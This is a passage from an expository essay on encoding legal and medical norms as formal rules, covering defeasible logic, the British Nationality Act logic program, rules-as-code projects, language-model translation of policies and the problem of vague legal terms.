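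The type of rule used to encode an exception affects what the program concludes. Suppose a traffic code prohibits U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign permits them. If the exception is encoded as an obligation with priority over the prohibition, the program concludes that drivers must turn when the sign is present. A permission rule avoids this, and so does a defeater, which only blocks the prohibition. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses defeaters for strong permissions. One of its examples is a traffic code that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right if it is safe. The program also needs a constitutive rule that turning right counts as proceeding, or it won't recognise the permission as an exception to the prohibition.

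Defeaters suit permissions, which only have to lift a prohibition, but not refusals, which have to create one. Using a defeater for a refusal was the second fault in Dennis and Perea del Olmo's encoding of Mrs A.

### One patient and three sets of facts

With these materials, an encoder can write the hospital's three norms as three defeasible rules:

```
c1:  no_consent                  =>  FORBIDDEN: treat
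c2:  emergency, cannot_consent   =>  PERMITTED: treat
c3:  valid_refusal               =>  FORBIDDEN: treat

priorities:  c2 > c1,   c3 > c2
```

The rules and priorities stay the same throughout the woman's case, and only the facts grow.

| Facts entered | Applicable rules | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| `no_consent` | c1 | Forbidden |
| The same, plus `emergency` and `cannot_consent` | c1, c2 | Permitted |
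| The same, plus `valid_refusal` | c1, c2, c3 | Forbidden |

The conclusion changes twice across the three sets of facts, although the rules stay the same. On the first set, c1 supports the prohibition. The only rule against it is c2, whose conditions are not among the facts, so the prohibition holds. On the second set, c2 supports a permission. Rules c1 and c3 oppose it, but c2 has priority over c1, and c3 does not apply because nobody has entered a refusal, so the permission holds. On the third set, c3 applies and has priority over c2, the only rule in favour of treatment, so the permission no longer holds.

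The result depends heavily on the priorities. If the encoder omits `c3 > c2`, the program can prove neither the prohibition nor the permission on the third set of facts. Treatment is then weakly permitted because the program can't prove a prohibition, and software that allows anything not provably forbidden would let the transfusion go ahead against a valid refusal. Requiring a strong permission would prevent this and seems the better default here, although under a code with few explicit permissions it would block much ordinary care.

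The program also treats a missing fact as a failed condition. An ambulance crew that hasn't looked in the handbag gets the same permission as a crew that looked and found nothing. The encoder could add a condition to c2, such as `searched_for_refusal`, but the search might delay urgent treatment. Some areas of law set a default for missing facts. IHL, for example, presumes that a person of doubtful status is a civilian.

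### Computing cost

Maher proves that a program can compute all the conclusions of a theory in time proportional to the theory's size. The program first translates defeaters and priorities into ordinary defeasible rules, which lengthens the theory by at most a constant factor. Whenever it then proves a condition, it deletes that condition from every rule, and whenever it shows that a condition is unprovable, it deletes every rule that contains it. Each occurrence of a condition is deleted at most once, so the total work stays proportional to the length of the theory. Governatori and colleagues prove the same linear bound for their version of the logic, which includes obligations and permissions.

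The result holds only if the theory is finite, its priorities contain no cycles, and its rules contain no variables. A rule with variables stands for all its instances, one for each way of filling in the names, and the number of instances can become very large. Maher and colleagues calculate that with 100,000 names in the data and three variables that occur only in a rule's conditions, a program may have to check 10^15 instances to show that a single conclusion fails. The consent rule avoids this problem because both of its variables, the patient and the treatment, also occur in its conclusion. But a rule might let someone decide for a patient if a document registered at an office appoints them, and the variables for the document and the office would then occur only in the rule's conditions. Maher and colleagues designed a different defeasible logic that does not need proofs of failure, and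 ran it on up to a billion facts.

For most codes of conduct, the amount of computation required is unlikely to be the obstacle. Neufeld's software translated each situation in a version of the game Pac-Man into a defeasible theory, then used a theorem prover to check whether the agent's action was forbidden, so that it could punish the agent for violations during training. A hospital would need far more predicates than the game, but it also makes far fewer decisions per minute.

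### Other ways to represent exceptions

In Raymond Reiter's default logic (1980), a rule adds its conclusion if its condition holds and its justification is consistent with everything accepted so far. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) explains that applying the rules in a different order can produce different and even contradictory sets of conclusions. With the hospital code, starting from c1 would give the prohibition and starting from c2 the permission. John Horty added priorities to default logic and treats each default as a reason for its conclusion. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes two versions of his theory, one with a fixed order of priority and one in which the order is derived from default rules and can change with the case. With the second, a hospital could write that a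 refusal normally outranks an emergency, but not if the refusal is twenty years old. According to Maher, when a conflict between two rules is unresolved, default logic allows either rule to apply, while defeasible logic applies neither. For a program that acts on patients, applying neither is safer if the program then calls a person.

Answer set programming gets by without priorities. Its rules can contain a special "not", which means that the program cannot derive the condition:

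```
forbidden   IF  no_consent AND not permitted
permitted   IF  emergency AND cannot_consent AND not valid_refusal
forbidden   IF  valid_refusal
```

The program looks for answer sets, which are sets of conclusions that the rules support and that fit with what each "not" assumes. These three rules give one answer set for each set of facts about the woman, with the same conclusions as before. If the encoder instead writes two rules that each apply only when the other's conclusion is absent, there are two answer sets, and someone has to decide whether a conclusion must appear in both. Maher notes that checking for this is co-NP-hard, which means that every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, though that matters little for a few dozen consent rules. A missing fact no longer prevents the program from answering, but the exceptions are back inside the conditions, so adding one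 means editing an old rule.

Argumentation frameworks, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, represent a dispute as a set of arguments and the attacks between them. In the woman's case, the argument from missing consent and the argument from the emergency attack each other, but only the emergency argument's attack succeeds, because that argument has priority. The argument from the refusal defeats the emergency argument. Nothing defeats the refusal argument, so it stands, and the argument from missing consent stands again because the only argument that defeated it has fallen. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (2017) gives transparency as a reason for this approach, since people can follow an exchange of arguments more easily than a formal derivation. This seems right for a doctor who has to explain a refusal to a family, though the conclusions still depend on the same priorities.

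### Where priorities come from

Lawyers traditionally use three rules to resolve conflicts between norms. A more specific norm prevails over a more general one, a later norm over an earlier one, and a norm from a higher source, such as a constitution, over one from a lower source.

Specificity explains why c2 beats c1. Every patient who is unable to consent has not consented, so c2 covers a subset of the cases that c1 covers. But specificity can't rank c3 against c2, because a person can have signed a refusal without being in an emergency, or be in an emergency without having signed one. The encoder could make c3 more specific than c2 by rewriting it as a rule about emergency patients with a valid refusal. But the encoder would have to decide that the refusal prevails before writing that rule, so the rewrite only hides the decision. If all three norms come from one code that the hospital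 adopted on one day, the other two tests don't help either. The priority then has to come from the text of the code or from a judgment that the patient's earlier choice matters more than saving her life.

The tests for deciding which norm prevails can also conflict with each other. An old statute on transfusions may be more specific than a new statute on emergency care, so specificity favours the old statute and date favours the new one. If the encoder enters both priorities, they form a cycle, which defeasible logic does not allow. Horty's variable priorities let an encoder write the tests themselves as default rules and rank them, for example by putting source above date. But lawyers don't agree on a complete ranking of the tests, and at some level someone has to enter an order that no further rule justifies.

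Governatori and colleagues give an example based on the Italian constitution, in which a public employer may favour women or disabled people in hiring but has only one post. No other legal provision settles the choice, so they propose balancing the two options on the facts of the case and recording the result as an order of preference. Their logic can store and apply that order, but the balancing takes place outside it.

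### The objection from defeasibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that nobody can define a legal concept by listing conditions that always suffice for it. An offer and an acceptance make a contract unless there was fraud, duress, or something else that defeats the claim, and the list of such exceptions is open-ended. If he is right, any if-then rule for "valid contract" or "valid refusal" will be incomplete.

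Some moral philosophers take the objection further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes W. D. Ross, who developed the idea of prima facie duties, as a moderate case. Ross thought that general principles can state which features of an act matter morally, but that it isn't useful to look for exceptionless principles about what a person ought to do overall. Jonathan Dancy denies that a feature always counts in the same way. On his view, called holism about reasons, a consideration that favours an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny can be a reason to make it, a reason to keep quiet, or neither. Dancy is a particularist. Particularists hold, in various forms, that morality does not depend on principles. Dancy's own entry for the encyclopedia, *Moral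 Particularism*, describes principles as at best "crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need.

Defeasible logic answers much of this. The woman's case shows that a rule can have exceptions and still be usable, and that a program can revise a conclusion as often as the facts require. A prima facie duty looks much like a defeasible rule. Even holism is easy to represent, so it doesn't by itself rule out encoding. Under one rule, a funny remark is worth making, and under another that takes priority, a funny remark at a funeral is not, so the same feature counts in opposite directions under a short list of general rules. Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) takes up Dancy's argument and uses defaults that can exclude other defaults, so that a consideration can lose all its force in some contexts.

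Ross's duties are hard to represent because he thought their importance depends on the circumstances. Variable priorities capture some of this. But under the proof procedure above, a rule overridden by a stronger one is still overridden when ten others support the same conclusion, unless at least one of them has priority over the stronger rule. Ten weaker reasons against an operation therefore cannot together outweigh one stronger reason for it. Systems that use weights, including some that learn them from cases, can add reasons up, but they need a source for the weights.

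A more basic objection is that the logic handles only exceptions that somebody has written. Suppose the woman signed her refusal as a member of a religious group but left it last spring, and her daughter says she later asked a surgeon about transfusions. None of the three rules covers this, so the program still forbids treatment, although a doctor would at least hesitate to withhold it.

The encoder can repair this without changing any existing rule by adding a rule c4, which permits treatment if the patient has clearly acted against her refusal, and giving it priority over c3. The program then permits the transfusion, because c4 beats c3 and c2 still beats c1. However, the encoder did not learn from the logic that c4 was missing. Teng objects in *Evaluating Defaults* that people adjust default rules until they get the results they want, which means they must know those results beforehand.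 Teng thinks default rules need an independent test of validity. This objection seems less damaging for law than for science, since courts and legislatures have the authority to decide what the results should be, but it applies fully to cases they have not yet considered.

An encoder might try to complete the list with a catch-all exception, such as `other_serious_reason`. This makes the code more faithful to Hart's open "unless", but a person has to judge whether the predicate holds, and the program can't detect by itself when that judgment is needed. For example, the program may never receive the daughter's information if the admission form has no field for it.

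How much the rejoinder matters depends on the norm. A legislature can decide that a ban has only the exceptions it lists, so an encoder who copies the list captures the whole law, even if the law is harsh in some cases. Much of medical ethics has no authority that can declare a list of exceptions complete. On the view the encyclopedia calls principled particularism, some principle explains each moral truth, but no finite set of principles explains them all. If that is correct, every encoding of medical ethics will be wrong about some possible cases, however many exceptions the encoder adds. An encoding could still be a useful guide, since the encyclopedia distinguishes principles that explain why acts are right from principles that help people choose. But the encyclopedia also notes that applying a guide may take judgment and sensitivity, and a program that runs c1 to c4 has only the predicates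 someone has entered.

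## Translating a legal text into rules

The rules c1 to c3 each came from one short sentence of an invented hospital code. A real statute spreads a single norm over several sections, gives ordinary words special definitions and refers to other statutes. Getting from such a text to a set of rules takes roughly seven steps:

1. Choose the authoritative version of the text and record its date.
2. Split each provision into conditions, exceptions and a conclusion.
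3. Name a predicate for each condition, and reuse the name wherever the text means the same thing.
4. Mark each rule as constitutive or regulative, and each regulative rule as an obligation, a prohibition or a permission.
5. Follow every definition and cross-reference.
6. Label each rule with the section it comes from, so that rules and text stay parallel.
7. Run the rules on cases whose outcome lawyers agree on.

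*Explainability by design* (2025) describes a method for producing rules in defeasible deontic logic. It makes the last step part of the translation, so an encoder prepares test scenarios together with the rules. In practice, encoders go through the steps more than once because later sections of a statute repeatedly force them to revise the predicates they chose for earlier ones, as happened in the best-known project of this kind.

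### The British Nationality Act as a program

In July and August 1983 a student at Imperial College London, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic, without expert legal help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, estimate the whole formalisation at about 500 rules. They wrote it in a form of logic close to the programming language Prolog, in which each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions. They chose the Act because it was controversial, fairly self-contained and so new that no case law had built up around it.

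Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after commencement is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or is settled in the country. In simplified notation, with y for the date of birth:

```
citizen(x)       IF   born_in_UK(x, y)
                 AND  on_or_after_commencement(y)
                 AND  parent(z, x)
                 AND  qualifies(z, y)

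qualifies(z, y)  IF   citizen_on(z, y)
                 OR   settled_in_UK(z, y)
```

Encoding the second condition already requires step 5. The Act defines "after commencement" to include the day it came into force, 1 January 1983, so an encoder who relied on the ordinary meaning of "after" would wrongly exclude babies born that day.

Both rules are constitutive and contain no obligations or prohibitions. Most of the Act's first four parts are like this, so the program did not need a deontic logic and Chisholm's paradox did not arise. The parts Sadri left out include the criminal offences and some of the Home Secretary's discretionary decisions. The project is therefore good evidence that logic can represent legal definitions, but it provides much less evidence about encoding duties.

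The encoders first had to revise their rules because of section 1(3), which lets some children register as citizens if they are not already citizens under section 1(1) or 1(2). The program therefore has to record under which section a person is a citizen, and since when, so they replaced `citizen(x)` with "x acquires British citizenship on date y by section 1.1". Section 48 then added rules for children whose father or mother died before the birth. Section 47 caused more difficulty because it makes some children legitimate when their parents later marry, and under section 50 a man counts as the father only of his legitimate children. Whether z is a parent of x can therefore change over time, so the encoders had to add a date to `parent` in every rule that used it.

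One clause depends on whether someone would have become a citizen if he had not died. The group handled such clauses by writing a second set of rules for people who had died but otherwise met the conditions. They call this "extremely tedious". It also means the rules no longer match the structure of the text, because a phrase the drafters used to save space becomes many rules. Once there were hundreds of rules, how easy a change was depended on how well the encoders had chosen a predicate earlier, which was largely a matter of luck.

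### The abandoned infant

Section 1(2) treats a newborn baby found abandoned in the United Kingdom as born there, after commencement, to a parent who qualifies, "unless the contrary is shown".

For most exceptions in the Act, the group used negation as failure, the special "not" of answer set programming, which holds when every attempt to prove a condition fails. It suits exceptions where the encoder can assume that the rules and facts are complete. The abandoned infant needs more care. Leaving aside the place and date of birth, the rule is:

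```
citizen(x)  IF   found_as_abandoned_newborn(x)
            AND  not no_qualifying_parent(x)
```

An encoder might define the last predicate in the obvious way:

```
no_qualifying_parent(x)  IF  not has_qualifying_parent(x)
```

Suppose nobody knows who the parents are. The program cannot prove that the baby has a qualifying parent, so it concludes that there is none. The second condition of the citizenship rule then fails, and the baby is not a citizen, which is the opposite of what section 1(2) provides. Sergot and colleagues therefore defined the predicate positively, so that it holds only when both parents are known and neither qualifies:

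```
no_qualifying_parent(x)  IF   father(f, x)
                         AND  mother(m, x)
                         AND  does_not_qualify(f, x)
                         AND  does_not_qualify(m, x)
```

| What is known about the parents | Obvious definition | Positive definition |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not a citizen | Citizen |
| The mother does not qualify; the father is unknown | Not a citizen | Citizen |
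| Neither qualifies | Not a citizen | Not a citizen |
| The mother qualifies; the father is unknown | Citizen | Citizen |

With the obvious definition, the baby is a citizen only if someone proves that a parent qualifies, so the presumption has no effect. The same mistake in an encoding of Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I would remove the presumption that people whose status is in doubt are civilians.

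The repair is also incomplete. To prove `does_not_qualify`, the program would have to rule out every route by which the parent could have become a citizen, and the Act has too many, so the group had the program ask the user instead. They also noticed that if both parents turn up later and neither qualified, the program withdraws the child's citizenship. The Act has no provision for this, and its drafters do not seem to have considered it. The Act's wording implies that the baby is a citizen from birth, but the group deliberately used the date of discovery because the date of birth is usually unknown. The two dates differ by a matter of days at most, but a program that calculated an entitlement from the date of discovery would include that error.

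### Clauses that depend on an official's opinion

Section 3(4) allows the Secretary of State to extend a period from twelve months to six years if he "thinks fit" in the special circumstances of a case. The group wrote one rule with the twelve-month period and a second with the six-year period and the added condition that the Secretary of State has decided to apply it. The program does not predict his decision but takes as input whether he has made it.

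This seems right for anyone who wants to know whether a person is a citizen, since that depends on what the official decided. It doesn't help the official, to whom the clause gives a conditional permission. The two rules don't specify what makes circumstances special, or when refusing to extend the period would be unlawful.

The program handles vague terms such as "good character" more simply. It can assume that they apply and give a qualified answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. The qualification makes the assumption clear, but the user may still have to decide the hardest part of the case.

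### What the project claimed and what critics made of it

Sergot and colleagues claimed that logic programming could handle a realistic statute, that the rules stayed close enough to its wording for people to check them, and that the program could explain its answers. In a sample session about Peter, born on 3 May 1983, and his father William, the user can type "why" to learn the reason for a question and "how" to see the rule behind a conclusion. The group thought such programs could help drafters test legislation before it took effect, and officials who had helped draft the Act made a similar observation when they saw the program in January 1984. The group acknowledged that they had run only a few tests, had no plan to build a working service, and had not addressed the "much more difficult" problem of simulating legal reasoning.

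Philip Leith attacked the project in 1986 and looked back on the dispute in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010). He argues that judges interpret legislation in a social context, and that logic programming "gutted" legislation by discarding that context. He thinks lawyers accepted the approach because their teachers had taught them a simplistic view of law as a set of rules. He also says that legal expert systems went largely unused and that most were little different from checklists.

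His further complaint, that the group misunderstood logic, is less convincing. He calls their if-then rules counterfactuals, but the rule for section 1(1) is an ordinary conditional. Sergot and colleagues discuss the Act's real counterfactuals separately, as a problem they had not fully solved.

*The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, an assessment by the computational law research project COHUBICOL, notes that the program treats the Act in isolation from other law, includes no court decisions, and lets the user decide what vague terms mean, although only courts and tribunals can do so with authority. The lack of court decisions was hardly a fault in 1983, because none existed yet. Once courts began to interpret the Act, the rules would have needed revision even if Parliament had not amended it. This criticism therefore applies less to the original translation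 than to continued use of the program without updates.

### Rules as code

Governments took up the idea again under the name "rules as code". COHUBICOL finds no settled agreement on what the term covers, but in practice it includes encoding existing statutes and drafting statutes in prose and code at the same time. Early projects treated encoding as a literal, section-by-section translation of the text. In a report on encoding an Australian statute on the design and distribution of financial products, Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) describe a shift from literal translation towards openly interpretive strategies.

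LegalRuleML, a format for storing and exchanging legal rules, is a technical standard for step 6. As Steen and Fuenmayor explain, its rules are meant to correspond one to one with their sources. It distinguishes prescriptive statements, which can conclude with an obligation, permission or prohibition, from constitutive statements, which cannot. By design, the format does not specify which logic gives "obligation" its meaning, so a LegalRuleML file is not yet a complete encoding, and two organisations can derive different duties from the same file.

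For tax and benefit law, where the text often amounts to a calculation, the leading example is Catala, a programming language that Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented in 2021. A Catala program includes the text of the statute, with each piece of code placed after the article it implements. The programmer writes the general rule as a default and adds exceptions where the statute adds them, much as in default logic, so a later article need not require changes to earlier code. A lawyer and a programmer work through the text together. When the team encoded French family benefits, they found a bug in the official implementation. This seems a better argument for encoding than most, because the state was already running an encoding of that law and the remaining question was whether anybody could check it.

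Checking the formulas against the legal text requires people who understand both law and formal logic. Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos, who modelled the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, point out that legal experts have to validate the formulas but are unlikely to know the formalism. One response is to give lawyers something easier to read. Ha-Thanh Nguyen and colleagues turn Vietnamese inheritance law into a tree of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person making the will is a natural person (in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms into Formal Representations*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022). A lawyer can follow such a tree without training in logic. But a tree fixes the order of the questions, and the paper gives a worked example without testing whether lawyers make fewer mistakes when they use the tree.

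### Several people encoding the same text

Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, tested whether competent encoders would produce much the same rules from the same legal text, as they would if translation were mechanical. In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act 1968 in Turnip, a language that implements defeasible deontic logic. They had up to seven and a half hours each week. In the first week they encoded four sections on fair dealing, which permit some uses of a work without the owner's consent, and could not talk to one another. In the second week they agreed on key predicates in a two-hour meeting, then each separately encoded three other sections, on the nature, existence and infringement of copyright.

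The researchers measured similarity by dividing the number of items two encoders shared by the average number they wrote. If two people wrote 50 and 70 predicates and had 30 in common, they would score 50%. The researchers then cleaned up the files, for instance by standardising names and tenses and correcting rules that would not run, and measured similarity again.

| Average similarity between pairs | Week 1 | Week 2 |
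|---|---|---|
| Predicates, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Predicates, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Agreeing on a vocabulary probably helped a good deal, but the experiment can't show how much. It had three participants and no comparison group, and the sections changed each week, so the second set may have been easier to encode the same way. Even after the meeting and the cleaning, most rules still differed.

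These figures measure similarity of wording, not agreement about the law. "If A or B, then C" has the same effect as the two rules "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", but the measure treats them as different. One participant excluded computer programs from a rule by adding a negative condition, while another wrote a separate exception with priority over the rule, and both versions were technically sound. A more informative test would run all three encodings on the same fifty disputes and count how often they gave the same answer.

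Other differences could change an answer. For the exception covering "research or study", one participant wrote a single predicate and another wrote eight. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, so the single predicate risks losing a legal distinction. Another section lists matters that a decision-maker "shall" have regard to. Two participants encoded these as obligations, but one encoded them as plain facts, so a decision-maker who ignored the list would not violate any rule in that encoding.

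Some passages were hard for all the participants. One section says that the matters a court must consider "include" those on a list, so an encoder who treats the list as complete changes the law. Another refers to "the first-mentioned work", and the reader has to work out which work that is. Where a term was vague, the participants put an asterisk in the predicate's description to show that it needed human interpretation.

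Witt and colleagues conclude that checking code against the conventions of the language is not enough, and they add a procedure based on how Australian courts read statutes. The encoder reads the provision, rereads it in the context of the whole Act, considers Parliament's purpose, and, if doubt remains, turns to the courts' general presumptions about legislation. Coding starts only at the fifth of six steps, when she returns to the text and writes rules, which she then tests against decided cases. The procedure has not yet been properly tested, because the team ran only preliminary tests with selected cases.

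Engineers face the same difficulty with traffic law. In the volume edited by Borges and colleagues, Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center report on formalising part of German road traffic law for automated vehicles. They call the central issue the "congruence problem", which is whether a rule as encoded in the vehicle has the same meaning as it does in law. Human drivers apply traffic rules with a high tolerance for faults, but a developer has to settle on an interpretation in advance and show the authorities that the vehicle complies with it.

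### Language models as translators

Encoding by hand is slow, so researchers have tried giving the work to large language models. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) describes a system for encoding the rules of a university, the Asian Institute of Technology. The system extracted 443 rules from the 1,663 sentences in five policy documents, which total 81 pages. A language model first classifies each sentence as an obligation, a permission, a prohibition or none of these. It then rewrites each rule as a formula in first-order logic with one deontic operator. A fixed procedure turns the formula into a constraint in SHACL, a language for checking whether a database meets stated conditions. When a formula is malformed, the system returns it to the model with the error message.

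The model's classifications matched the human ones in 86.9% of cases. On a test set of 69 constraints, the system scored 0.866 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the output that is correct with the share of the correct items that the output includes. Translating by way of formulas worked for 351 of the 443 rules. The other 92, mostly long compound sentences and sentences with embedded lists, were translated more directly.

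The system performed much worse on 200 clauses from lease contracts, where the average F1 for classification dropped from 0.810 to 0.370 and the F1 for permissions was 0.038. Leases often grant a permission with the words "shall be entitled", but the system treats "shall" as a sign of obligation, so it can read a tenant's right as a duty.

A model may also invent predicates, which is a less visible failure. Without a list of property names to choose from, it may write a constraint on a property that does not exist in the institution's database, so the constraint checks nothing. On 15 rules from the General Data Protection Regulation, only one property name matched the intended vocabulary without such a list, compared with eleven when the model had to choose from one.

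People also misclassify sentences. Kaewsawee and colleagues had to relabel twelve sentences they first labelled as permissions. Ten contained a "may" that limited an obligation, and two contained "may not", which expressed a prohibition. After such corrections, a human reference set is still the best standard available, but it depends partly on the annotators' judgment.

### Well-formed, consistent and faithful

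An encoding is well-formed if the program accepts it, consistent if it yields no contradictory conclusions, and faithful if it gives the same outcomes as the law. Software can automatically check whether an encoding is well-formed, and often whether it is consistent. The obvious definition for the abandoned infant was well-formed and consistent but not faithful, because it denied citizenship to the babies Parliament wanted to protect.

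An example in *PolicyKG* has the same defect. The policy requires all students to pay tuition fees before each semester. The formula requires only that every student pay a fee, and the resulting constraint checks for at least one payment, so a student who paid once, three years ago, would apparently pass. A permission to live off campus "from the second semester" likewise loses its time limit and covers first-semester students too. Kaewsawee and colleagues also report that repeated runs on the same machine produce identical output. This is useful for auditing but doesn't show that the translation is correct.

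A faithful encoding can be inconsistent. If two regulations conflict, as the two on disclosing an infection do, a faithful encoding contains the conflict, and an encoder who removes it has decided something that the legislature left undecided. The only way to test faithfulness is to run the rules on decided cases, or on scenarios that lawyers have answered without seeing the code, and compare the results. If the person who misread a section also writes the tests, the encoding will pass them despite the error.

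### Who gave the encoder authority?

Every choice described so far, from splitting "research or study" to dating an infant's citizenship, is an interpretation of the law. Legislatures make statutes and courts settle what they mean, but nobody has given a research assistant, a software company or a language model the power to do so. Witt and colleagues explain that in Australia only the courts can interpret a statute conclusively, and they may hear a matter only if it concerns an immediate right, duty or liability. An encoder who is unsure about a section therefore can't ask a court in advance and has to guess. If a court later rules that she guessed wrong, the program may already have processed a great many cases, as happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

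Morris (2020) replies that people should regard an encoding as a representation of one interpretation of the law. It then resembles a solicitor's letter of advice, which also interprets statutes without authority and which nobody thinks illegitimate. This reply works well for programs that advise, but less well when an agency or a hospital acts on the output, because that one interpretation then governs everyone the institution deals with until somebody with the money and patience to sue gets it overturned.

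An official encoding, published by the legislature or the responsible department, would come from a body with some responsibility for the law. It would also spare every bank and hospital from producing its own version. But a department's reading does not bind the courts, so under a constitution like Australia's an official encoding is still provisional. A legislature could enact the encoding as law. If it kept the prose as well, it would need a rule for cases where the two differ, and if the prose prevailed, the encoding would again be provisional.

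Drafting the prose and the code together goes further, because the encoder's questions come up while someone has the authority to answer them. If the drafters of the British Nationality Act had tested section 1(2) as a program, they would have had to decide what happens when an abandoned child's parents are later found. Layman Allen had already proposed logic as a drafting tool in 1957. However, Witt and colleagues warn that drafters who want code may adopt strict categories where a legislature has good reason to leave a term open, for example so that courts can apply it to new technology. Co-drafting also comes too late for existing law. States are not about to redraft Additional Protocol I with programmers, so anyone encoding "excessive" has to work with the wording agreed in 1977.

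Linking each rule to its source makes the encoder's choices easier to contest, though it doesn't settle the question of authority. When the nationality program concludes that Peter is a citizen, it cites section 1.1, so a lawyer can compare the rule with the text. But the lawyer can't tell from a section number alone why the encoder read the section as she did. The asterisked notes in the Australian experiment come closer to explaining this, since they mark the vague term and refer the reader to the case law. An encoder could also note which reading she rejected and why.

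## Applying vague terms to facts

An encoder who marks a vague term with an asterisk leaves whoever runs the program to judge whether the term applies. Even a perfect translation of a statute yields no conclusion until a person or other software determines whether its predicates hold in the particular case. Legal philosophers have argued about this step since the 1950s, mostly using one invented rule as their example.

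### Vehicles in the park

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the unclear ones its penumbra. In the penumbra, the meaning of the word does not settle the case, and a judge has to consider what the rule ought to achieve. This division would suit an encoder well, since the program could decide cases about cars and refer cases about roller skates to a person.

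In *Positivism and fidelity to law*, Fuller (1958) replied with a counterexample in which some patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the ban should apply to it. Fuller concluded that interpreters look for the purpose of a whole provision, not the meanings of its individual words. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller insisted that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself.

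The truck example seems to support a narrower conclusion. "Vehicle" applies to the truck, and the doubt is about whether the ban should have an exception. In defeasible logic, an encoder can keep `vehicle(truck)` true and add a rule for monuments. But someone has to notice that the exception is needed, and a program that refers cases to a person only when a predicate is doubtful won't refer this one. Suppose a hospital bans mobile phones in intensive care, and a patient who has lost her voice speaks through an app on her phone. Nobody doubts that her device is a phone, so the program instructs the nurse to take it away without referring the case for review.

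### Open texture, vagueness and discretion

Hart borrowed the term "open texture" from Friedrich Waismann, who introduced it in 1945. *The Dynamics of Open Texture* (Kendrick, 2023) defines a predicate as open-textured if there is some object for which neither the way people use the word nor any other fact determines whether the predicate applies. One of Waismann's examples was a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. "Gold" isn't vague in ordinary use, but nobody has decided whether to call such a substance gold, and nobody can list all such surprises in advance.

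Encoders can easily confuse open texture with other reasons why a term is hard to apply, which need different treatment.

| Difficulty | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity: the term has several meanings | "Capacity" as the ability to make one decision, or as a person's general legal status | Choose a meaning and record the choice |
| Vagueness: the term has no sharp boundary | "Newborn" | Set a cut-off |
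| Evaluation: applying the term requires a value judgment | "Reasonable", or "excessive" in IHL | Leave the judgment to a person, guided by criteria and past decisions |
| Delegated discretion: the law lets an official decide | "Thinks fit" | Enter the official's decision as a fact |

A treatment that works for one difficulty can do harm when applied to another. A 28-day cut-off for "newborn" is somewhat arbitrary but harmless, whereas a rule that ten minutes is a "reasonable" time to explain an operation decides in advance what the law left to be judged case by case. Open texture also remains after most of these treatments. For example, the 28-day limit doesn't settle how to count the age of a baby from an artificial womb. *The challenge of open-texture in law* proposes measuring how much open texture a legal document contains, so that encoders can judge whether encoding it is feasible.

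### Setting a cut-off or splitting the term

The predicate "has capacity to decide" is both vague and evaluative. Understanding comes in degrees, and somebody has to judge how much is enough. An encoder could stipulate a cut-off on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of cognitive functions scored from 0 to 30:

```
has_capacity(x, t)  IF  test_score(x) >= 20
```

Two doctors with the same score sheet would always agree, but the condition doesn't include the treatment t. A patient who scores 18 may understand a flu vaccination well, while one who scores 26 may be convinced that her gangrenous foot is healthy.

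Paul Appelbaum's group deliberately set no cut-off score for its interview, the standard research instrument for assessing capacity. *Neuroethics and treatment without consent* explains that the more serious the consequences of a decision, the more ability a patient should need to make it. An encoder could raise the threshold as the consequences become more serious, but would then need a scale of seriousness, which is another evaluation. The same article reports thresholds for a standardised task with three options and two pieces of information for and against each, and warns that these thresholds do not easily carry over to more complex real-life decisions.

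Splitting the term into parts works better. Section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lists four abilities, and many research instruments use a similar list: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. A doctor can ask about each ability separately, and two doctors who disagree can find out which one they disagree about. But the parts are vague too. *Assessment of decisional capacity*, a review of such instruments, found that some assess appreciation by whether patients acknowledge their illness and the possible treatments, others by whether they can anticipate the consequences of a decision, and several by both. A woman who accepts that she has cancer but is sure that it will disappear by spring without treatment would pass the first test and fail the second.

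The encoder could keep splitting "appreciation" into smaller parts. A sensible place to stop is where trained assessors mostly agree, which she can find out only by testing them. They may not agree on the whole term. *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients* notes that there is no standard procedure for assessing capacity to consent and that physicians can differ widely in what they count as capacity.

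### Reasoning from past cases

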